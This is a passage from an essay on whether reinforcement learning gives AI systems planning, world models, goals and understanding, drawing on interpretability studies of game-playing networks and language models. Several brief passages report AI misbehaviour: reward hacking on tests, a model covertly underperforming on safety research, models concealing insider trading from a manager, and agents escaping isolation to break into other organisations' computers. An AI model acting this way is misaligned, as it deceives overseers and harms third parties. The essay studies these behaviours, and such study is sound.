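Looking only for human concepts is limiting when a system plays better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people lacked. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose in a position with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two, treating each such direction as a candidate concept.

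The researchers kept a candidate concept only if it was teachable. To test this, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero to match the final version's move probabilities on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether the earlier version chose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also removed concepts that they could describe just as well using human games as using AlphaZero's own.

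Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to a square it could have reached in one move. The grandmaster had moved the bishop there directly. The pawn advance mattered because it weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen in one possible continuation.

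Each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the gains amount to between one and five more correct answers. There was no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The evidence that AlphaZero uses such directions is somewhat stronger. Schut and colleagues used the same general approach to find directions for familiar strategic themes, and pushing the activations along them made AlphaZero solve more puzzles on those themes.

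The concepts came from self-play, but in the teaching test, the student version of AlphaZero learned them by supervised learning from the final version's answers. Learning from a small set of these examples was also far faster than learning through self-play. So RL produced knowledge that human games didn't contain, but a network could learn that knowledge by supervised learning.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

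The clearest evidence of planning inside an RL-trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a DRC, a network that passes information through its layers three times before each move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it neither a world model nor a search procedure.

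The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction, and other probes to predict where the player would walk. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves before starting, the predictions became more accurate and the network solved more levels.

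To test whether these routes guided the network's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then altered the activations to mark the squares on the short route "never" and a square at the start of the long route with an arrow pointing along it. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size using untrained probes.

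| Layer altered | Player walks the long way | Control | Box goes the long way | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in another DRC network. The network keeps a set of grids in its memory, and a high number at a square in the "right" grid means that the network will push a box right when the box reaches that square. Learned weights extend each route one square at a time in the appropriate direction, so they encode where a push sends a box. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps so that another route can form.

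When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 59 of these grids had stored from earlier moves, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to 37 grids that didn't store routes reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 levels, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4.

This complicates philosophical distinctions that depend on how engineers classify an algorithm. Butlin suggested that systems which search forward through a model may act for reasons. The DRC has learned part of a model and something very like a search, although it wasn't designed with either. However, both groups of researchers studied networks trained by RL, so their results don't show whether the same network would form plans if it learned by copying a skilled player. It might have to, since the right move often depends on where the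 boxes need to go later.

### Look-ahead learned from labels

Research on Leela Chess Zero comes closer to answering this. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a Leela network trained by supervised learning to match the results of searches by an earlier Leela model. The training data came from a system that played against itself, so the network is a mixed case, but in Butlin's terms it is closer to the mimic than to the original.

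They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to take it, then gives checkmate with a rook. If the network looks ahead, it should have information about the rook's move before it has moved the knight. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this square by square:

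1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability it gave to the right move.
2. They changed a small detail of the position that mattered to the solution, such as the place of one piece, and recorded the new activations.
3. They ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position.

This is called activation patching. Replacing the activations for the square where the rook would land two moves later (counting each player's turn as a move) typically did a lot of damage. In the tenth layer, the average effect over all puzzles was enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most damaging unrelated square would on average have reduced it only to about 37 per cent.

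Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, seriously harmed the network's performance in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the square of the player's move after next with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

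*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces in Leela of moves as far ahead as the seventh move, though the probes were much less accurate at that distance. Leela also considers more than one line of play. When there were two good lines and Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one, the network often switched to the other.

Even so, the network doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, and 87 per cent involved a sacrifice. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves. When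 Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

Leela shows that supervised learning can produce look-ahead in a network, at least when the labels come from a program that looks ahead. The labels gave only the result of the search for each position, so the network had to learn its own way of reaching that result. Jenner's group suggest that the transformer trained on Stockfish's scores may also have learned to look ahead, since it is similar to Leela in design and strength.

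### Boards reconstructed from lists of moves

Some networks have learned about a game without receiving a reward or copying the results of a search. In the best-known case, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the type used for language models, on records of Othello games. It learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without being shown a board or told the rules. In Othello, placing a disc turns over any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of the same colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

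Probes could nevertheless recover the state of the board from the network's activations. When the researchers altered the activations to change the colour of a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work well if they classify discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Adam Karvonen found that a network trained on written records of chess games also represents the state of the board.

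These networks learned from examples alone, and the Othello interventions show that Othello-GPT uses the board it has reconstructed. It must also have learned something about the consequences of moves, or it couldn't track the discs as they change colour. But Jenner's group point out that tracking the present position is different from looking ahead. Leela receives the position as its input and works out future moves, while Othello-GPT has to work out the position itself. Training it to predict legal moves doesn't reward it for preferring one future to another.

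Predicting text sometimes requires a guess about what comes later. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model already had activations for a word that could end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line leading to a different rhyme, and when they inserted an unrelated word, it often wrote a line ending in that word. The activations for the ending word therefore partly determined the words leading up to it.

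This looks like planning, and pre-training could plausibly produce it, because the opening of a rhyming line is easier to predict with some information about how the line will end. But the model had also been trained with RL after pre-training, so the experiment can't show which kind of training was responsible. Repeating it on the model from before RL would be a more direct test.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

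These studies all examine particular networks, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any system that can achieve a wide enough range of goals contains a world model. The result makes precise Levine's argument that anyone could learn what a set of levers does by asking a capable agent for different outcomes.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. There are at least two actions, and the probabilities of what follows each action don't change over time. The agent receives a goal and follows a fixed rule for pursuing it. A goal may be a sequence, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's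 chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any agent could have.

By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate such estimates, with an error no larger than

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

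Suppose pulling a lever opens a door half the time and $\delta$ is 0.1. The largest possible error is then about 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even if $\delta$ is 0.99, which allows the agent to fail at nearly everything, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of about 10,000. The guarantee is less useful for very rare events, because a small absolute error may still be many times larger than the event's probability.

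In the proof, the observer offers the agent a choice of two bets. Suppose the lever opens the door 70 per cent of the time, though the observer doesn't know this. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. The agent must pull the lever ten times, returning to the starting point after each pull, and the door must open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The agent has to commit to one of these.

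If $r$ is 6, "more than 6" has a 65 per cent chance of being true, so a perfect agent chooses that bet. If $r$ is 7, "at most 7" has a 62 per cent chance, so the agent switches. The observer concludes from the switch that the door opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. More pulls narrow this range. The formula includes $\delta$ because an imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two bets are nearly equal, which makes the switching point less clear.

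The argument doesn't work for agents that pursue only immediate results. An agent with one pull to open the door needs to know which lever is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. This exception resembles Butlin's treatment of bandit problems, but his condition concerns how a system learned, while the theorem concerns what it can do.

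The proof does not depend on how the system was trained. If a supervised network copied a capable agent perfectly, including its response to every goal, an observer could extract the same world model from both. In the group's experiment, the agent learned from records of random actions in an environment with 20 states. It failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model from its choices.

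The theorem is also weaker than the paper's title may suggest. It shows that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. The theorem would also hold for an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history. It does not apply to AlphaZero, KataGo or the Sokoban network, because each learned to pursue one kind of goal in one game. Researchers have to examine those networks to find out whether they contain a model of their world.

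## Language models trained both ways

A language model comes closer than any Go program to covering the wide range of goals that Richens and colleagues' theorem requires, because a user can ask it for almost anything. It is also harder to classify, because supervised learning teaches the network to write fluent prose and working code before RL begins.

### Five stages of training

Suppose the task is to fix a program that should sort invoices by date but puts some in the wrong order. Tasks like this might appear at every stage of a network's training.

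In self-supervised pre-training, the model learns to predict text such as a page from a programming forum where one person describes a problem and another answers. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers supply a much smaller collection of requests with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers using the same calculation. In both stages the text exists before the model sees it, so a bad prediction doesn't change the next input.

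When RL from human ratings begins, a language model's outputs start to affect its later inputs during training. The model now writes its own answer, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If it opens with the claim that the program stores dates as text, the rest of the answer has to continue from that claim, whether or not it was a good start. A reward model trained on people's ratings then scores the answer.

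The simplest version applies REINFORCE, so the score $G$ for the whole answer multiplies the update for every token in it:

$$G\times\sum_t \nabla\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The first token gets the same $G$ as the last, so if answers that begin by listing possible causes of the fault tend to score well, the model can learn to begin that way, even though the list itself receives no reward.

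RL on checkable tasks keeps this arrangement but replaces the rating with a test. A computer runs the repaired program on some sample invoices, and the model gets a reward of 1 if they come out in the right order. (A program that simply prints the expected list would pass too.)

In RL with tools, the model opens a file, runs the program, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the program again, perhaps for hundreds of steps before any reward. Its inputs now include things that it didn't write but that depend on its actions, such as the error message.

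| Stage | Feedback | What the model's outputs change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The next token of an existing text | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning on examples | The next token of a good answer | Nothing |
| RL from human ratings | A score for the whole answer | The rest of its own answer |
| RL on checkable tasks | The result of a test | The rest of its own answer |
| RL with tools | Usually the result of the finished task | Its own text, the files it edits and what the tools return |

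RL on single answers can be described in two ways. If each token is an action, an answer is a long episode with a delayed reward. If the whole answer is one action, the model faces something like a bandit problem, since its answer has no effect on the next request. The two descriptions are equally valid mathematically, but systems that only solve bandit problems generally fail Butlin's test for agency.

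### Butlin's changing verdict

In 2022, Butlin said that base models, which have had only pre-training, are not agents, because their outputs don't affect their inputs in training. He thought that the way people use these models obscures this, because a model that writes long texts would benefit from being able to prepare for later words.

Butlin considered a possible exception, in which a base model learns to do something like beam search internally. Translation programs often use this method to develop several candidate sentences at once and compare their probabilities before choosing one. The model might similarly choose a word based partly on which words could follow. Butlin denied that even this would be agency if it served only to predict the next word. By that standard, the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku would not show agency if they came from pre-training alone.

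But he also described how a base model could become part of an agent. A chatbot might use its training on human dialogue to predict how the user would respond to each of several possible remarks. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations and chose its remark accordingly, it would be acting for instrumental value. Pre-training supplies the prediction, but not the evaluation or the choice.

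In his 2024 paper, he is more willing to count language models as agents, according to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*. He treats a chatbot without any fine-tuning as a borderline case. Its weights don't change during a conversation, but it can pick up patterns from the conversation's text and adjust its later answers. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether it does this systematically enough. He does count chatbots trained by RL on human ratings as agents, but with a qualification about what they have learned to do. Because their training rewards single answers, they have learned to write one token for the sake of later tokens, but not to make one remark for the sake of a later stage of the conversation.

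The clearest cases are language agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly, store its memories as text and carry out the actions it names. In the best-known example, 25 simulated characters live in a small town. At each step, the program gives the model a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories, and the model generates the character's next action. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event. Butlin counts these characters as agents because their memories and periodic reflections let them learn what works. He is more confident about Reflexion, in which a language model evaluates its own attempts and uses the lessons in later ones.

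Both systems can learn without changing the model's weights, because they store what they learn as text. A model with only supervised training could in principle do the same, if it were good enough at using its notes. The later criterion therefore no longer separates systems trained by RL from the rest. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* also emphasizes the surrounding program, with its memory, planning and action selection, and adds that an ordinary chatbot may already be a language agent on some definitions.

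Butlin still doubts that these agents have desires. According to the slides, he sets two conditions for having them. The system must choose its actions by practical reasoning, which succeeds or fails depending on whether the actions serve the system's objectives. It must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, as people do when frustration leads them to give something up. The characters in the simulated town fail the second condition, because designers write their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories. Whether they meet the first depends on whether the underlying model learned practical reasoning in training or only learned to imitate people who reason.

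### Training on one rule and testing on another

If RL teaches a language model something that examples don't, the difference should appear when the task changes. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this with a model called Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which takes both text and images. ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning.)

One task is a card game in which the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, a jack, queen or king counts as 10, so a correct answer for a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king is $10\times3-4-2$. In the test, the prompt sets the king's value to 13. The same formula would then give 33, so the model has to find a new one, such as $13+3+4\times2$. The other task is finding the way through city streets from written directions. In training the model answers with compass directions such as "north", and in the test with relative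 ones such as "left".

The model first had some supervised fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues then compared the effects of more supervised fine-tuning and of RL, both using only the training rule. During RL, a checking program returned a reward and a short written comment, and the model could revise its answer with all its earlier attempts in its context. The table shows the share of games solved or of steps chosen correctly under the unfamiliar rule.

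| Task | Starting point | After more fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent probably occurred because the model kept answering "north" when the prompt asked for "left". Worse navigation alone would not explain so large a fall. Every fine-tuning example contained a compass direction, so training raised the probability of compass directions regardless of what the prompt said about the rule.

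RL also helped when the cards changed colour or the streets belonged to a different city, and it made the model better at reading the cards. But the gains in the card game were small, and after RL the model still failed about 85 per cent of the time under the new rule. The RL model had help from the checker's comments and chances to revise, and Chu and colleagues found that allowing more revisions improved its performance on unfamiliar versions. They also found that RL needed the initial fine-tuning, because without it the model's output format was too unstable.

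*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the explanation in the training data and proposes filtering the examples used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to help it catch up. RL already does some filtering. In a common method, the model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the average for that question. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, none scores above the average and the question has no effect on training. Training therefore concentrates on questions the model answers correctly only some of the time. Engineers could select similar questions for SFT, but they would have to keep updating the selection as the model improved.

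The same paper notes that supervised learning on another model's answers, known as distillation, can match or beat RL in relatively small models. So the claim that "SFT memorizes" isn't true of every set of examples.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Most models trained by RL on checkable tasks give more right answers than they did before. They may have learned to solve new problems, or they may be solving more consistently the problems they could already solve now and then. Yue and colleagues tried to separate these in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving each model many attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

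$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first 20 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second, because training has concentrated on the approach that worked most often.

| Attempts per problem | Base model's average score | Average score after RL |
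|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better than the base models when given one or a few attempts, but worse when given many. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the RL-trained models used. Distillation, by contrast, could give a model new reasoning patterns.

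This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's argument. Supervised training added new patterns, while reinforcement learning made existing abilities more reliable. However, the new patterns came from a teacher, which had to acquire them somehow.

However, the result is less damaging to RL than it first appears. A base model gives some probability to every possible text, so in a sense it already contains every solution. A program that typed random tokens would also solve every problem eventually, but we wouldn't say it could do mathematics. Going from one success in a thousand attempts to nine in ten is a large part of what we ordinarily mean by learning to do something. Scoring a model on hundreds of attempts also rewards lucky guesses if the test checks only the final answer and there are few plausible answers.

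The finding also concerns particular ways of doing RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The order of tasks could matter because a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. If it solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts and training allows 16, the chance that any attempt earns a reward is only 0.16 per cent. If practice on easier problems first raises the success rate to one in 20, the chance is 56 per cent, and RL can teach the model to solve the hard problem. AlphaGo Zero rose far above its random starting point, but it used search to improve its training targets, and simple RL on a language model's answers has no comparable step.

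Self-play is another way to produce a steady supply of suitable tasks. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes language models that played simple two-player games against copies of themselves, including Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The models then improved on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, and did better than models fine-tuned on 25,000 expert games, so in this comparison experience worked better than examples. Kuhn poker contains no algebra, so playing it is unlikely to have taught the models any. It more probably trained them to use methods they had already met in pre-training, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. If so, *SPIRAL* is compatible with Yue's conclusion, though it also suggests that learning to use existing knowledge is quite valuable.

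### From knowing to doing

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues found a similar gap between having a method and using it. They gave language models bandit problems, and the models tended to settle too early on the option that had given the best rewards so far. A model could describe a sensible strategy in its written reasoning and then not follow it. RL on the models' own reasoning made them explore more and narrowed the gap. This partly supports Sutton's view that reading about action isn't enough. However, Lampinen and colleagues' networks learned to experiment from recorded experiments, which shows that suitable examples can teach exploration too.

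Failures of this kind make it hard to tell from behaviour whether a model is pursuing a goal. A model that walks into a wall might have no goal, or it might be wrong about where the wall is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the moves and the internal activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model received a text map between 7 and 15 squares across and had to reach a goal square one step at a time.

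The model chose the best move less often as the maps got larger and had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as moving up and to the right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that the goal in the prompt didn't fully override this association.

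They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The reconstructions placed the model and the goal roughly correctly but were vague about walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. The model may have been heading for the goal with a faulty map, but an inaccurate map would also make many bad moves look sensible by chance, because in an open area two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real map better than the reconstructed one. Altering activations changed the moves only when the researchers did it in all layers at once, so they couldn't establish that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

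Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used the same model and tried to measure how far its actions depart from its own information. They decoded a probability for each possible state $s$, and inferred from the model's choices a value $V(s,a)$ for where each action $a$ would lead. The gap for the action it actually took is

$$R=\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_s[V(s,a')]-\mathbb{E}_s[V(s,a)]$$

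For example, the model might be 80 per cent sure that it is below the door and 20 per cent sure that it is to the left of it. If going through the door is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, moving up has an expected value of 0.8 and moving right has an expected value of 0.2. A model that moves right has a gap of 0.6. Uncertainty doesn't explain this gap, because moving up was the better choice given the model's own probabilities.

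Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to act immediately and 0.27 when it could write out its reasoning first. The model's decoded position became less precise after reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from a clearer picture of the map. The gap figures are rough, because the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In three more striking cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

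The written reasoning strongly influenced the model's choice of move. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence asserting that the second-favourite move was correct. The model switched every time when it had given the move it would otherwise have chosen a probability below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 95 per cent. An irrelevant sentence changed the choice less than a tenth of the time. By contrast, pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move worked in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction.

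When such a model reasons, its own text is therefore part of the environment it responds to. But neither group compared the model with a version from before RL, so their results don't show which stage of training caused the behaviour they measured.

### Working for a preferred outcome

People usually work harder to get things they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether this is also true of seven language models. The researchers first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to its choices. The rankings were consistent and correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Some were disturbing. For example, models valued the lives of people from some countries more than those of people from others, which their developers presumably hadn't intended.

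The models then wrote entries for imaginary competitions. A model might be told to write an essay arguing that cities should replace street parking with bicycle lanes, and told that if the essay won, a sponsor would pay to save 60 giant pandas. Each model wrote two versions, one for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better without seeing the promised outcome. The other tasks were summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

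| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a great effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes was indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Instructions to make an effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28, so the models had room to improve and the judges could recognise improvement.

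In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a more informal account of the experiment, a reader objects that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply is that harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the quality of the work. That answers part of the objection, but training against harmful requests may teach a model to react to certain words whether or not it treats the situation as real. The post also reports that the models wrote no better when 1,000 human lives were at stake than when nothing was.

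*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion. When models rated one task as more motivating than another, they were more likely to choose it, and their reported motivation correlated with effort and performance. This is compatible with the earlier result, because this study compares different tasks, while the earlier one holds the task fixed and changes the prize. A model that rates a task as motivating may in effect be predicting how well it will do, as the reply in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* points out.

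Butlin's account, on which a system's goals come from its training, makes the panda result less surprising. RL has rewarded these models for producing good answers, and has never made the quality of an essay depend on what happened to any animals. A model could therefore have goals in his sense without working any harder for an outcome it ranks highly. The consistent rankings need another explanation, and Butlin's 2026 slides, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, may point to one. He says that in language models, internal states that seem to represent things as good or bad look more like an effect of modelling a persona than of RL. A model that has learned to write as a particular character will give answers that suit the character, and these can be consistent even if the model doesn't work towards the outcomes it ranks highly.

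RL can nevertheless change how much effort a model puts into different kinds of task. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed less of its work on coding tasks presented as safety research than on similar tasks presented as capabilities research. The gap grew during RL, and OpenAI could not determine why.

### Whose objective it is

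Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that no experiment has yet justified attributing such behaviour to an objective of the model's own. The paper's main example is deception.

A program can appear to plan a deception by chance. Suppose one coin flip decides whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and another decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it will announce the trade and not admit it, though nothing in the program connects the two decisions. Language models also choose tokens partly at random, so a false answer may be one that the model gave a low probability. Even if the probability was high, the answer may be an ordinary mistake.

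Shkolnikov tried to rule out such explanations in experiments on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models read a story in which a trading program called Alpha uses inside information and then has to report to a manager. When the manager didn't already know about the source, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when the manager did. The possibility of misleading someone therefore affected the answers, though much less when the question was worded negatively.

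Next, giving Alpha the objective of maximising returns increased concealment both when concealment protected the profits and when it forfeited them. A model pursuing that objective should have concealed less in the second case. This suggests that the models were writing what a profit-hungry trader would say in such a story, without working out what would serve the trader. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory, because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below the planned standard. In another experiment, giving Alpha a motive to conceal had much less effect than adding a description of how to do it, which raised concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

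Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. A language model's answer depends on its training, its input and some randomness in the choice of tokens. If the prompt supplied the objective, or the training data contained the strategy, the behaviour can be fully explained without an objective of the model's own. The same reasoning applies to models that act over many steps. In one incident, models taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their intended isolation and broke into another organisation's computers. The prompt had given them the task, and the surrounding program kept calling them until a fixed stopping condition was met. Shkolnikov takes this as strong evidence that the models are capable and hard to control, but not as evidence that they have malicious aims.

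This seems right as advice about evidence, but it is too strict as a standard for what belongs to a system. Training and input also explain everything AlphaZero does, so by this reasoning winning isn't AlphaZero's own objective. People's aims also come from their genes and upbringing, and we don't usually conclude that those aims belong to someone else. In Butlin's view, a goal is the system's own because it comes from the right kind of training.

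The narrower claim that RL has given a model an objective would be easier to test. If it has, the tendency should be weak or absent before RL, it should persist when the prompt and the surrounding program change, and the model should change its methods when they stop working. Showing that the tendency grew during RL would meet only part of this test. Rewards may have strengthened a reluctance that the model had already learned from characters in text, or the tendency may be a by-product of something else that earned reward. Telling these explanations apart would require checkpoints from different stages of training, which outside researchers seldom have for the leading models.

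## Whether competence gained by acting is understanding

Showing that reinforcement learning had given a model an objective of its own would not establish that the model understands what it is doing. "Understanding" can mean several things that usually go together in people. Someone who understands why Black is losing a chess game knows how the pieces depend on one another and can use this knowledge to win. Her thoughts are also about that position, so they can be right or wrong about it. And she has a conscious experience of understanding it.

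"Understanding" can mean practical grasp, aboutness (which philosophers call "intentionality") or conscious comprehension. A machine might have one of these without the others, and learning in a perception-decision-action loop might help with one but make no difference to another.

### Practical grasp

The case that the loop between action and feedback makes reinforcement learning agents different in kind is strongest on the question of understanding. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) point out that an agent acts on expectations that the results can prove wrong, so every action is also an experiment. One of their examples is AlphaZero's discovery of new moves through self-play.

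Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, make the stronger claim that genuine understanding can't develop without intervening in the world, which constantly tests an animal's best models. They start from active inference, a theory on which brains are models that predict and control what an organism senses as it acts. An animal uses its model to stay alive, so the model has to get the consequences of the animal's actions right. Generative AI systems learn passively, and their models never have to meet this requirement.

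In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) use an example from Goddu, Noë and Thompson to contrast prediction learned by watching with understanding gained through action. A system that has watched many traffic lights can predict that yellow will follow green and red will follow yellow. If the light breaks, or someone has to stop the traffic, that system has nothing else to rely on. A system that understands its surroundings through action could intervene and explore. Rafiee and Sutton say the two systems differ in kind, not in accuracy.

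The traffic-light example correctly describes a system that has only watched working lights, but a driving program trained by RL in a town where the lights never failed would handle a failure no better. A network trained on an electrician's records, including the tests he ran and their results, might be able to choose useful tests. Lampinen and colleagues' networks learned to carry out new experiments from records of this sort. The example therefore shows that a system needs information about interventions, but not that it must have made them itself.

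The three most relevant systems all have some practical grasp. AlphaZero can exploit relations between the pieces that grandmasters had to learn from it. Ruoss and colleagues' supervised chess transformer can find good moves in positions that were not in its training data. A language model trained by RL can handle a far wider range of tasks, but much less consistently. It may write a working program and then, in a simple maze, make a detour to fetch a key that opens nothing.

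Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, asked in a 2021 paper whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. One of these standards is insight, in which an animal works out a solution by trying possibilities in its head. Halina argued that AlphaGo does something comparable when it searches through possible continuations of a game. But it lacks the generality that creative problem solving also involves, since it can't apply what it has learned about Go to anything else.

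If she is right, this part of AlphaGo's insight comes from the search, which DeepMind's engineers wrote. The search worked better with the network trained on human games than with the one trained further by RL. So AlphaGo may well show a kind of insight, but that insight didn't come from learning from consequences.

### The lookup table and the spectator

AlphaZero's ability to beat everyone at chess doesn't show that it understands the game, because a lookup table listing the best move in every position would beat everyone too. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by finding each remark in a giant database and giving the stored reply. Tables that play perfectly already exist for chess endings with up to seven pieces, and nobody thinks that they understand endings.

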